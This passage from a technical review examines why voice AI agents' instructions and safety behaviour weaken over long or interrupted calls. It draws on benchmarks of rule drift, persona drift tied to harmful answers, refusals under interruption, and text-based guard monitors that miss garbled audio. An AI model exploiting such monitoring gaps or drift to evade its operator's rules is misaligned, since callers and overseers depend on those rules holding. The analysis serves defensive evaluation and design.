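The word error rates are a particular worry for anyone who plans to monitor a call by reading text. In one late exchange, Raon-SpeechChat generated the text "Let me know when Alright", but the audio sounded closer to "Shyash sh". A guard model that reads the generated text would pass such a reply even though the caller would hear noise.

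None of this measures how well the models follow rules, because Kim and colleagues gave them almost no instructions. PersonaPlex's entire prompt was "You enjoy having a good conversation." The breakdowns still matter, since an agent that has stopped answering can't follow an instruction such as giving callers an emergency number. Moshi and PersonaPlex also keep only the latest four minutes in their context window. When the researchers stated a fact at the start and asked about it after five minutes of silence, PersonaPlex couldn't recall it.

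The patterns largely held when Kim and colleagues had GPT-Live play the user, interrupting and occasionally saying "mhmm", so the caller being considerate doesn't explain the results either. The same paper offers remedies that keep these models working for longer. But the findings apply to small open models as released, and they give no good reason to expect the same of GPT-Live.

### Newer commercial models

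The commercial models in these studies are now old. The two GPT-4o versions date from December 2024 and June 2025, and OpenAI has since released several generations of GPT-Realtime as well as GPT-Live. Tests of the newer systems show encouraging general ability but provide little evidence about drift.

The longest conversations are in *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which ran GPT-Live, GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live through ten dialogues of 22 to 24 turns. The simulated user asked 52 questions whose answers depended on earlier turns. Some were trick questions, such as which store to go to when nobody had named one. Gemini answered 88 percent correctly, GPT-Live 85 percent and GPT-Realtime 67 percent. Moshi, PersonaPlex and Freeze-Omni scored between 14 and 35 percent. Most of GPT-Realtime's failures were missing replies, so open models aren't the only ones that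 fail to respond.

Each of those dialogues opened with a request to keep replies under ten words, which is very close to the repair line's "briefly". The main results don't show how long the systems complied, because He and colleagues report one score for each system over all its conversations rather than a score for each turn. They also didn't test safety. They did find that an instruction about manner can fail immediately. When asked to whisper, Gemini did so in eight of ten cases and the two OpenAI systems in two.

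Scores on Audio MultiChallenge have risen quickly. On Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard, GPT-Realtime passed 20 percent of the conversations when answering in speech, and GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 35 percent. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 reached 48 percent at its highest reasoning setting. Even at the next setting down, the model took 2.33 seconds to start speaking, compared with 1.12 seconds at the lowest, so the highest setting may be too slow for an operator to use.

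The score behind this gain combines four skills: keeping to an earlier instruction, recalling details, staying consistent and handling a speaker's corrections. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* presents the gain as better instruction following. The pass rates understate everyday performance because contributors kept each recorded conversation going until a model failed. Instruction scores held up with longer recordings, but consistency fell from 33 percent of tasks passed with under a minute of user speech to 20 percent with three to five minutes. Because every model received the same prepared replies, the benchmark can't measure how a model's own earlier mistakes affect the rest of a conversation.

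Actual calls can be far longer than any of these tests. In eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained*, Atty Eleti, OpenAI's product lead for voice, described conversations of 30 to 40 minutes. Kim and colleagues stopped their diagnostic runs at ten minutes, and *Style Amnesia* ended its tests after four replies.

### Rules that nobody has tested over a call

Of the repair line's five types of rule, only manner has been tested directly for drift in speech. Full-Duplex-Bench-v2's safety tasks test the content rule only partially, because they give each conversation a single score. None of these studies tests whether an agent still admits to being an AI when a caller asks late in a call. None tests an action rule either. Full-Duplex-Bench-v2 includes a restaurant booking but scores it from the conversation, so a model that says the right things could still book the wrong slot in real use.

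The standing duty is also untested, but two results suggest that models will have trouble with it. Audio MultiChallenge includes conditional instructions, which apply only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Within eight turns, every model that Gosai and colleagues tested did worse on these than on instructions that applied all the time. In InteractionBench, GPT-Live was told to correct the user's grammar on request, but it sometimes offered corrections unasked, such as "You don't need a comma".

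An agent told to speak slowly can copy its own earlier turns, but that can't help much with a rule that applies only when the caller mentions gas, because the agent has no earlier examples of following it. A direct test would be easy to design. It would play the remark about rotten eggs in the first, tenth and twentieth minute of otherwise similar calls and compare how often the agent gives the emergency number. Reliably detecting a fall from 99 to 95 percent would take roughly 300 calls at each point.

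## Why do instructions lose force in long conversations?

Text models show rule drift too, so speech can't be the whole explanation. For SEQUOR, the text benchmark from the previous section, Canaverde and colleagues tested 11 models on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. A simulated user asked everyday questions and set rules for the answers, such as "Don't use any pronouns." The researchers took these rules from real chats and discarded any that models tend to follow without being told. A reply counted as correct only if it obeyed every rule in force at that turn.

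| Rules in force | Accuracy lost from turn 1 to turn 50, average of all models | Same, best model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule throughout | 26% | at most 12% |
| Three rules from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at first, with others added later until there are three | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the only commercial model tested, did best. The 11 percent fall for a single rule in the paper's summary is close to Gemini's result, and the average model lost more than twice as much.

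A language model scored the replies, and when the researchers tested it on replies of known quality, it wrongly failed about one in nine of the compliant ones. Such errors lower the scores at every turn, but they shouldn't produce a decline, because the model scored each reply separately and so couldn't become stricter as a conversation went on. The bigger limitation is that Canaverde and colleagues left out rules about content, so their results apply most directly to instructions like the repair line's "calmly and briefly". The rules also came from the user rather than a system prompt.

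### How far back the instruction is

Models can follow an instruction less as a conversation grows, even when its text is still in the context window. In SEQUOR, accuracy fell when the user added and replaced rules at random, although the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns. In other SEQUOR conversations, instructions could have dropped out of the context window, because the software discarded the oldest turns of any conversation that outgrew it.

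Another possibility is that a model's attention spreads over a growing history, leaving less for the instruction. The attention measurements in *Style Amnesia* fit this idea, but they come from one model and don't establish a cause. SEQUOR offers a more informative test because in some conversations the user replaced the rule every ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level with each new rule, at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41. If length alone weakened instructions, accuracy should have been lower when a new rule came after forty turns of text. The number of turns since the user stated the rule seems to matter more than the total length.

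Length may still do some harm, since accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had after the first turn. But by turn 12 the history contains ten replies written under the old rule, and the faster drop may come from the model slipping back toward them. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Either way, this is a problem for operators because they put their rules in the system prompt, which is the oldest text in any call and gets further from the current turn as the call goes on.

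### Rules that pile up

The losses in SEQUOR were larger with three rules than with one, but part of the difference comes from counting only replies that follow all three. Suppose a model follows each rule in 90 percent of replies at first and 80 percent later, and that the rules don't affect each other. The share of replies that obey all three then falls from 73 to 51 percent, a drop of 22 points, compared with 10 points for each rule alone.

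The 63 percent figure for added rules is even harder to interpret, because it compares a first turn with one rule to a last turn with three. In the same example, going from one rule to three would lower the score from 90 to 73 percent even if no rule lost any force.

Models with three rules to follow did worse if the user had introduced them one at a time than if all three had been there from the start, so the number of rules can't explain the difference. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or combining them with the new ones. The scores don't show which rule the models broke, so they may instead have kept the old rules and neglected the latest.

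A phone call combines both situations, because the operator gives its rules all at once and the caller then adds more, such as asking the model to speak up, call them Doctor, or not ring before nine. If the SEQUOR results carry over, each of these harmless requests could make the model follow the operator's rules a little less reliably. GPT-4o's scores fell when a user asked for an accent and then a slow pace, which suggests the same effect.

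### The model's own earlier answers

A model reads its own replies as part of the conversation, so a mistake in one reply can affect the next. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found the clearest evidence that earlier turns harm later replies. They split tasks such as writing code or solving a math problem across several turns. For example, the user asks how long it will take to make enough snowballs for a fight, and only mentions several turns later that two melt every 15 minutes. Across 15 text models and six kinds of task, performance averaged 39 percent lower than when the user gave the whole task at once.

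According to Laban and Hayashi, models do worse when a task is split over several turns because they guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely too much on that answer when the real details arrive. Rewording wasn't to blame, since models kept 95 percent of their original performance when the researchers put the same pieces into a single message. Length wasn't the main cause either. In a smaller experiment with two models, the loss appeared as soon as the researchers split a task over two turns, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference.

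One variation of the experiment comes close to isolating this effect. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated every requirement in one message, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6. With the same requirements in a single message and no earlier conversation, it scored 90.9. In both cases the latest message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier turns. The cause could be the model's wrong answers in those turns or just the extra text. Deleting the model's earlier messages while keeping the user's would help distinguish the two.

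Medical questions give a different result. In *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected real exchanges between patients and physicians from an online forum and had five text models answer the patients' questions in order. Scored from 0 to 100 against the physicians' answers, GPT-5 fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72 to 47. Depending on the model, 35 to 44 percent of answers that followed a wrong answer were also wrong, compared with 6 to 22 percent of those that followed a correct one.

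Several wrong answers in a row could mean that one error caused the next, or that the case was difficult. To find out which, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the physicians' and ran the questions again. If the models' own mistakes had caused the decline, scores on the third question should have recovered. Instead, GPT-5's score dropped further, to 50, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 also did worse. Only Claude Haiku improved significantly, by less than four points. The researchers conclude that scores fall mainly because follow-up questions are harder.

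But the replacement changed the answers' length as well as their correctness. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's 386, so the models also lost a lot of their own explanation, which may have been useful. Both studies measure whether answers are right, but an accurate answer can still break a rule such as "give no repair advice."

The evidence on imitation is indirect for rules. Models in Audio MultiChallenge kept following an instruction when the script supplied earlier replies that obeyed it. In SEQUOR, models wrote their own replies, and accuracy declined even though most early replies obeyed the rule, so good examples in the history evidently aren't enough to keep a rule in force. SEQUOR's averages can't show whether one lapse makes the next more likely, but a researcher could test this by inserting a single lapse into otherwise identical conversations.

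### What the user says

Some of the decline in these experiments may be caused by the simulated users' odd behavior. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes Laban and Hayashi's explanation because Laban and Hayashi's simulated user never objected when the model made a wrong assumption, so the model had no reason to reconsider. The paper argues instead that models misread what the user wants, and rewriting the user's messages to make this clearer recovered much of the lost performance. Real callers usually correct mistakes that inconvenience them, such as the wrong day for an appointment. But a caller who wants help with a boiler is unlikely to object when the agent breaks a rule against giving it.

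Users can also move a model away from the helpful, cautious character that its developer trained it to have. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in three open text models. They had each model answer the same questions as itself and in up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces each token. The difference between the average activations for the default assistant and those for the roles gives a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its default character.

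The researchers then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the default in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy or pressed them about their own nature. Conversations of similar length produced very different amounts of drift, so length alone doesn't explain it.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said and less on where the model was before. If so, drift in character is more a response to the topic than a gradual loss, and it could reverse when the topic changes. However, the user's messages also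 depend on the conversation so far, so the two influences are hard to separate completely.

When an opening turn had moved the model further from its default character, the model was more likely to answer a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in two of the models, which is good evidence that distance from the default character is a cause of the harmful answers. However, that test used prompts designed to make a model adopt a harmful role, not long conversations.

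Most of the repair line's calls resemble the practical requests that kept models near their default. A call from someone frightened or distressed is more like the conversations that moved models away from it, and the emergency rule may matter most in those calls. The models in these conversations had no system prompt, so it's unclear how much an operator's instructions would help keep them near their default.

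### OpenAI's reports on long conversations

OpenAI warned in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long interactions. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. This is a failure of a standing duty, the type of rule for which speech research has no direct test. OpenAI gave no failure rate and didn't identify a mechanism.

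Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a new test made of long conversations that the company chose because models were likely to fail in them. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". At 95 percent, one in twenty of these hard conversations would still contain a failure if the figure counts whole conversations, and far more would if it counts single replies.

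OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a request that looks ordinary is dangerous because of something the user said earlier. After further training, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI reported these improvements without the rates before and after training, so they don't show how often the model still fails.

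OpenAI also reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models were worse at remembering instructions when they worked alone for hours or days, and that training them for this helped. Drift therefore isn't a fixed property of language models. But these reports are OpenAI's summaries of its own tests, and none gives separate results for voice.

### What speech adds

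Measuring how much speech itself contributes would require giving the same rule to a speech model and a comparable text model and following both through the same conversation. None of the studies above does this for rules, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) did something similar for memory in *Does Your Voice Assistant Remember?*. They took recorded conversations of at least ten turns and asked about details that one of the speakers had mentioned only once. Four open speech models answered aloud, and the text models they were built on answered in writing. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

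| Speech model | Its spoken answers | The text it generated alongside | Related text model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 2.35 | 2.50 | 4.10 |
| Lyra | 2.83 | 3.03 | 3.84 |
| Freeze-Omni | 2.00 | 2.57 | 4.03 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 2.64 | 3.58 | 4.06 |

Every speech model did worse than its text counterpart, but forgetting was only part of the reason. These models generate text along with their speech, and MiniCPM-o 2.6's text was much better than its audio. About two thirds of the gap between it and its text counterpart came from mispronouncing correct text. Pronunciation explains little of the gap for GLM-4-Voice and Lyra.

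All four speech models recalled their own remarks better than the user's. Lyra, for instance, scored 3.16 on recalling its own remarks and 2.51 on recalling the user's. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the conversation history, which contains the model's turns as both text and sound but the user's only as sound. The models also paid less attention to the relevant remark when it came from the user.

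This weakness affects the facts that an operator's rules depend on, though it may not affect the rules themselves, which usually reach the model as text. To book only a slot the caller has confirmed, the agent has to remember what the caller said. It also has to remember if the caller mentions a strange smell in passing and then goes back to talking about appointments. The study dates from February 2025 and covers only open models, so newer or commercial ones may remember far more.

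Speech also makes the history longer. If a speech model uses ten tokens per second of audio, a 20-minute call takes up 12,000 tokens, while a transcript at 2.5 words a second would need about 4,000. If attention were spread evenly, a 50-token rule would get 0.4 percent of it in the audio version and 1.2 percent in the transcript. Real models don't spread attention evenly, and the rate of ten tokens is only an assumption, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. A full-duplex model may also use tokens for silence, so the history would grow even when nobody is speaking.

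A cascaded system avoids most of that extra length, but its history contains whatever the speech recognizer wrote down. If the recognizer turns "Thursday" into "Tuesday", the language model has no recording to check, and the error stays in the history for the rest of the call unless someone corrects it. Kim and colleagues found little harm from such errors in one test, where software searched the earlier conversation for relevant remarks and gave them to the speech model as text. The search ranked the right remark first 57.7 percent of the time with recognized text and 58.3 percent with a perfect transcript. However, their recordings were clearer than a noisy phone line, and an average over thousands of questions can hide an occasional error in a word that matters, such as "gas" in "I can smell gas".

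## What do interruptions do to a rule?

An interruption can make the conversation history an inaccurate record of what the agent has told the caller. The caller's device may play only part of a sentence the model generated, and the caller may not take in everything that plays.

The caller in the earlier example cuts off the repair line's notice, "I'm an AI assistant, and this call may be recorded," after "assistant". At 2.5 words a second, the interruption comes 1.6 seconds into a four-second notice. A system that generates speech five times faster than it plays has already generated the notice by then, and all of it stays in the history unless the software removes the unplayed part.

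The model's later replies depend on that history. If the caller asks ten minutes later whether anyone is recording the call, the model may answer, "Yes, as I mentioned at the start." Nothing in the history would prompt it to repeat the notice, which appears there as already given. An auditor reading the same transcript would conclude that the agent had kept the rule. To avoid this kind of mistake, Bogavelli and colleagues tag apparent interruptions in EVA-Bench's transcripts as "likely cut off by user". Callers interrupt up to a quarter of responses in spoken dialogue systems, according to a 2015 study cited in *SpokenUS* (2026), so the problem could be common.

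*PACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the conversation history differs from the audio that was played. A speech model listed things such as fruits or the steps of a recipe, and a simulated user interrupted with a request like "Tell me more about this one." When the software only cancelled the rest of the reply, the model responded correctly in 25 percent of 108 cases. For that request, it was correct in 1 of 36 cases.

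The remedy relies on the user's browser, which reports how much audio it has played. After an interruption, the software gives the model the last five seconds of played audio, a spoken phrase identifying that audio as what the user heard, and then the user's new words. This raised accuracy to 96 percent. In a separate test, it delayed replies to interruptions by only 0.06 seconds. Supplying ten seconds of audio instead of five lowered accuracy to 66 percent, possibly because the model had more list items to confuse.

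The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real calls, and it didn't test rules. Not every failure came from unheard speech. When one list broke off at bananas, the model asked which fruit the user meant. Wang and colleagues compared their method only with software that left the history unchanged, although some voice interfaces already correct it.

### Trimming the history

OpenAI's older, turn-based interface removes unplayed speech from the history, which OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* calls truncating. With WebRTC, common in browsers, and SIP, common in phone systems, OpenAI's server manages the audio queue and truncates the history automatically. With a WebSocket, a general-purpose data connection, the operator's software plays the audio, so it has to stop playback, note the position and send the server the cutoff point, which is 1,600 milliseconds in the example. If the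 software doesn't send the cutoff point, the full notice stays in the history.

The model can't match its text to its audio precisely, so trimming doesn't produce a transcript that stops at the right word. An auditor who needs to know whether the word "recorded" played has to check the playback log or a recording.

Google's Gemini Live keeps in its history whatever it has already sent to the user's device, according to Wang and colleagues. If the device had received the whole notice, all ten words would presumably stay in the history, even though the caller heard only four.

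The gap should be smaller in a full-duplex model that generates speech at about the pace of the call. But even one second of queued audio holds two or three words, so an interruption could still cut off a phrase as short as "may be recorded".

### How models behave after an interruption

Even with a correct history, a model may not resume where it stopped. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 model configurations on 428 interruptions in scripted business calls. The system prompt gave the agent an ordered procedure, and the history ended where the user had cut in. If the user had only said "mm-hm", the agent should have continued its sentence from that point. OpenAI's models did this 7 to 31 percent of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 models 62 to 68 percent, and its newer Gemini 3 models 13 to 32 percent.

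When OpenAI's models failed, they restarted the sentence, commented on the "mm-hm" or said something new. Restarting the recording notice would do no harm, but moving on would leave it unfinished. The test didn't include GPT-Live, which can keep talking through an "mm-hm" if it recognizes that the caller isn't trying to take over.

The commercial models did better when the user changed the subject, passing 65 to 90 percent of the time. To pass, the agent had to deal with the new subject and then return to its procedure. But when a caller reports smelling gas, the repair line's agent must stop the booking and give the emergency number. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would carry out a standing duty like this one.

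In *MTR-DuplexBench*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared interrupted conversations directly with smooth ones. They ran 100 conversations of ten rounds for each of two tests. Each round contained a spoken question in one test and a harmful request in the other. The user waited for each reply to end in the smooth version, but cut in on every reply in the interrupted version, between a quarter and half of the way through.

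The systems were Moshi, Freeze-Omni, a turn-based speech model called VocalNet, and a cascaded system built around GPT-4o. VocalNet and the cascaded system can't listen while speaking, so the researchers assumed both systems would stop as soon as the user spoke. The table gives averages over all ten rounds.

| System | Followed the instruction, smooth | Followed the instruction, interrupted | Refused the harmful request, smooth | Refused the harmful request, interrupted |
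|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 41.9% | 42.3% | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| Freeze-Omni | 86.5% | 85.5% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| VocalNet | 92.6% | 93.3% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Cascaded system | 81.1% | 78.9% | 97.2% | 97.8% |

Interruptions made almost no difference. The largest gap was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance because the researchers ran each experiment only once. The number of rounds mattered more, but only for Moshi's instruction following. Moshi's score fell from 68 percent in the first round to an average of about 30 percent in the last five in smooth conversations, and from 69 to about 33 percent in those with interruptions.

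However, GPT-4o, acting as judge, counted an instruction as followed if the model made any attempt to do what the user had just asked, even an incomplete one. The questions were also unrelated, so no instruction had to last beyond its own round. The results show that repeated interruptions didn't stop these models from addressing the next request, but not whether a model told in the first round to give no repair advice would still comply in the tenth.

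The refusals are closer to a continuing rule because the model had to refuse in every round. But developers train models to refuse openly harmful requests. The repair line's ban on advice exists only in its prompt, and asking which valve comes first isn't obviously harmful.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the systems handled interruptions. To succeed, a system had to stop within two seconds and then answer the new request. Moshi succeeded in 73 percent of first rounds but averaged 54 percent over ten rounds. For Freeze-Omni, the figures were 76 and 57 percent. Ordinary turn-taking got worse too, so the interruptions probably weren't the main cause of the decline.

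Background speech was even harder for the systems to handle. A system should keep talking when it picks up a voice other than the caller's, but Moshi did so in only 26 percent of rounds, Freeze-Omni in 1 percent, and the other two never did. If a system stops for background speech, a television in the caller's kitchen could cut off the recording notice.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported "decreases in safety robustness" when people interrupted the model's output, intentionally or not. It gave no figures and listed this among risks for which safeguards were still at an early stage.

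Later tests haven't found a large effect, but none of them repeats the original observation. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o only as the text model in their cascaded system. In Full-Duplex-Bench-v2, GPT-Realtime's safety score was nearly the same whether the examiner sometimes interrupted or waited. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the new models were generally at least as safe as Advanced Voice Mode on deliberately difficult prompts, with two small declines that weren't statistically significant. It gives no separate result for interruptions.

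### "Actually, Friday instead"

A caller can also interrupt to change a request while the operator's software is still working on the old one. Suppose the caller has accepted Thursday at two, and the software is checking that the slot is still free. The caller cuts in with "Actually, Friday instead," and the agent stops talking, but the Thursday lookup continues because it runs separately from the audio. The lookup then shows that the slot is free, and since the software still has the caller's confirmation for Thursday, it could book the wrong day.

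OpenAI advises developers to prevent this by giving each version of a request a number. The table applies that advice to the repair line.

| Event | Current request | Confirmed slot | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller accepts Thursday at two | Version 1, Thursday | Thursday at two | Starts a lookup marked version 1 |
| "Actually, Friday instead" | Version 2, Friday | None | Clears the confirmation and starts a lookup marked version 2 |
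| The Thursday result arrives | Version 2, Friday | None | Discards the result because it belongs to version 1 |
| The Friday result arrives | Version 2, Friday | None | Passes the free slots to the agent, which offers them |
| The caller accepts Friday at three | Version 2, Friday | Friday at three | Checks that the date, slot and confirmation match, then books |

The software could instead try to cancel the Thursday lookup, but it shouldn't report the lookup as cancelled until it has checked. It also needs to compare versions before it books, because a check made just before the agent announces a result can stop an outdated announcement but can't undo a booking. If the Thursday booking has already gone through, the software has to deal with it before trying to make another.

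Version numbers work only once the software has registered the change to the request. GPT-Live's transcript ran about a second late in the trucking calls, and a Thursday booking submitted during that second would still pass the version check. Waiting a second or two before submitting a booking would catch some of these late corrections.

A model also has to recognize the correction, which is easy when a caller says "Friday instead" but harder when the caller says, "Oh, Thursday's my daughter's birthday." For this reason, OpenAI advises against keyword lists and recommends that the backend interpret the caller's words in context.

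Version numbers also can't determine what "yes" means when the caller says it between two slots the agent is reading out, because both slots belong to the same request. The caller may only be showing that they are listening.

The caller may also be agreeing to something that has since changed. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user hears "I can book 10am" and says "OK", but the model has already generated a change to 2pm that hasn't played yet, and the assistant books 2pm. Their design records the playback position when the user starts speaking, so software can tie an "OK" to a proposal the user could have heard in full. This safeguard is untested because it requires knowing which words match which part of the audio, and the version they tested didn't have that information.

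A simpler precaution is to offer one slot at a time. The agent can ask "Shall I book Friday at three?" and treat an answer as confirmation only if it comes after the question has finished playing.

### Delivering a disclosure

The operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by playing a recording of a required notice instead of instructing the model to say it. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* provides an instruction for requesting exact wording, but the acknowledgment shows only that the system accepted the instruction. The operator still has to check what the model said and whether the audio played. OpenAI similarly warns that GPT-Live may paraphrase a greeting, add to it or leave it out.

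A recorded clip has fixed wording and a known end. The operator's software holds back the model's speech while the clip plays and marks the notice as delivered only when playback finishes. If the caller cuts in after 1.6 seconds of a four-second clip, the software can detect that the notice is incomplete and replay it. Splitting the notice into two clips, one about the AI and one about recording, would let the software repeat only the part the caller missed.

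The model also needs a record of what happened, so the software can add a short factual note to the conversation, such as "The recording notice has not finished playing." Without this note, the model might tell a caller that it had already given the notice.

Playing the whole clip doesn't prove that the caller heard the notice. Someone who talks through all four seconds may have taken in none of it, so a careful operator would replay the clip if the caller spoke over it. Some disclosures also can't be scheduled. If a caller asks in the twelfth minute whether they are talking to a person, a clip can supply the wording, but a model still has to recognize the question.

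## Can the speaking model be made to hold its rules longer?

A recorded clip can deliver a fixed notice, but the speaking model still has to follow every rule that depends on what the caller says. Developers can remind the model of its rules, limit how much of the earlier conversation it keeps in context, train it on long calls, or let it reason while the call continues. Reminders are the only one of these that researchers have tested on an instruction meant to last a whole spoken conversation.

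### Reminding the model

Lin and colleagues tested reminders in *Style Amnesia*, the study in which speaking styles faded within four replies. Before each reply after the first, they asked the model which style the user had requested, then gave it the user's next remark. The commercial models answered correctly at least 93 percent of the time, so they could still state the instruction they were failing to follow. Stating it also made them follow it more often. The table gives the degradation rate *D*, the average drop in percentage points after the first reply, without and with the reminder.

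| Model | Sad voice | Indian accent | Slow voice | Fast voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.3 → 30.3 | 49.7 → 14.9 | 20.9 → 1.5 | 4.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 → 14.9 | 1.7 → 0.0 | 8.1 → 4.4 | 3.3 → 0.3 |
| Gemini Live | 21.3 → 17.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.7 → 0.7 | 9.7 → 6.3 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 14.0 → 11.0 | 5.0 → 5.3 | 27.0 → 24.7 | 27.0 → 29.0 |

GPT-4o mini improved most with reminders, but they didn't fully solve its problem. In the sad style, 85 percent of its replies sounded sad at first and about 55 percent did later, compared with 20 percent later without reminders. Step-Audio 2 mini's changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. When asked about its style, it named the right one only 55 to 89 percent of the time, and it sometimes named the wrong one or ignored the question.

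Reciting rules aloud during a live call takes time. At 2.5 words a second, "You asked me to speak sadly for the whole conversation" takes four seconds, and the repair line's five rules, at 55 words, take 22. The caller doesn't need to hear them, so a turn-based system could have the model write them as text instead. At 80 tokens a second, a realistic speed for a small model, writing all five would take about a second. The software could also request this text while the previous reply is still playing, which would hide most of the delay. A full-duplex model has no gap between turns in which to do this.

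Having the software insert the rule again as text would be faster than having the model state it, since a model reads much faster than it writes. The experiment doesn't show whether this would work as well, because the models always stated the instruction themselves. In the text benchmark SEQUOR, accuracy recovered when the user gave a new rule, which suggests that at least part of the benefit comes from having the instruction close to the reply.

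GPT-Live accepts extra instructions of up to 500 tokens each during a call. OpenAI says an instruction can interrupt speech in progress, and that the model may reply before processing the whole instruction or repeat its text to the caller. An operator who resends the rules every minute therefore risks having the agent read them aloud.

OpenAI also provides a way to test whether reminders are worth this risk. A developer can save a finished call and start several new sessions, or forks, from the point where it ended. A tester could record the repair line's call up to the eighteenth minute, fork it repeatedly, send a reminder in half of the forks, then play the remark about rotten eggs in all of them.

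### A new prompt for each stage

An operator can also divide the call into stages and give the model a short new prompt at each one. On the repair line, one prompt could cover the greeting, another the search for a slot, and another the booking. The model would then have fewer instructions to follow at once, and they would always be recent.

However, few of the repair line's rules belong to a single stage. The ban on repair advice, the calm manner and the gas warning apply throughout the call, so every stage's prompt has to include them. If the developer leaves the gas warning out of the booking prompt, the agent won't have that rule if the caller smells gas during booking.

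The closest evidence in speech comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that full-duplex models broke down in ten-minute simulations. To produce good examples for training, they restarted each model every 90 to 150 seconds with its original prompt and a summary of the conversation so far. With restarts, PersonaPlex scored 4.1 out of 5 for conversation quality in minutes eight to ten, compared with 1.3 without them. Raon-SpeechChat scored 4.5 with restarts and 1.6 without.

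These scores exaggerate the benefit, because Kim and colleagues discarded and regenerated any segment in which the model failed to answer or got stuck repeating itself. Each restart also began with two seconds of silence. Every restart used the same short, general prompt, so the experiment shows that restarts keep a model coherent, but it doesn't show that they help it follow rules.

GPT-Live's startup instructions can be up to 16,384 tokens long and can't be changed during a session. The developer can add instructions for a new stage, but the old ones stay in place. To replace the startup instructions, the developer has to start a new session and supply the earlier conversation as text, limited to 128 messages and 8,192 tokens. The new session doesn't receive the caller's earlier audio. Forking the session doesn't help, because the fork inherits the original instructions.

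### What the model keeps in memory

Restarts help partly because they shorten the history the model has to process. For each token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model produces the next token, it compares the current position with all the earlier keys to calculate how much attention each token gets, then combines the values in those proportions. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

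The cache grows throughout the call. Kim and colleagues calculated that Raon-SpeechChat adds at least 211 megabytes a minute, or about 4 gigabytes in 20 minutes. The model also slows down as it has more keys to compare. It processes the conversation in steps of 80 milliseconds. On the graphics processor they used, its main network took 29 milliseconds per step with one minute of history and 105 milliseconds with 20 minutes, which is too slow to keep up.

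PersonaPlex avoids this problem because it overwrites anything older than about four minutes. If its prompt is stored in the same space as the conversation, a rule in the prompt is overwritten too, and at that point the model can't follow it however well it has been trained.

GPT-Live keeps its original instructions when a long call nearly fills its context window. The window holds 128,000 tokens, including instructions, text and audio. During the call, the system summarizes older history in the background, but the running model doesn't use the summary. When the window is more than 90 percent full, the system starts a replacement voice engine within the same session. The replacement receives the original instructions and up to 8,192 tokens of history, which include recent messages and a summary of older ones if it is ready.

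This prevents the window from overflowing, but it may do little about drift in an ordinary call. If the audio from both sides uses 20 tokens a second in total, the window would take 96 minutes to become 90 percent full, and most calls would end before the system replaced anything. After a replacement, at most 8,192 tokens separate the original instructions from the current turn, so the model might follow its rules better than it did just before. OpenAI's guide includes no measurements of this.

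The guide says that instructions given at startup will be preserved, but it doesn't guarantee this for instructions added during the call, and it warns that the system may summarize or omit older details. If a caller asks in the fifth minute not to be phoned before nine, and the operator's software passes this on as an added instruction, the replacement engine may never receive it. Rules that apply to every call therefore belong in the startup instructions, and the software should keep its own list of rules added later and resend them periodically. For facts, OpenAI similarly advises developers to keep confirmed actions and the current state of the task in their own application.

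Kim and colleagues also tested a simpler approach that needs no summary or extra training. They kept the prompt and about the last ten seconds of conversation and deleted everything in between. This raised PersonaPlex's quality score in minutes eight to ten from 1.3 to 4.3, and Raon-SpeechChat's from 1.6 to 3.8. The share of MiniCPM-o 4.5's calls that ended early fell from two thirds to zero, although the model still left 30 percent of remarks unanswered.

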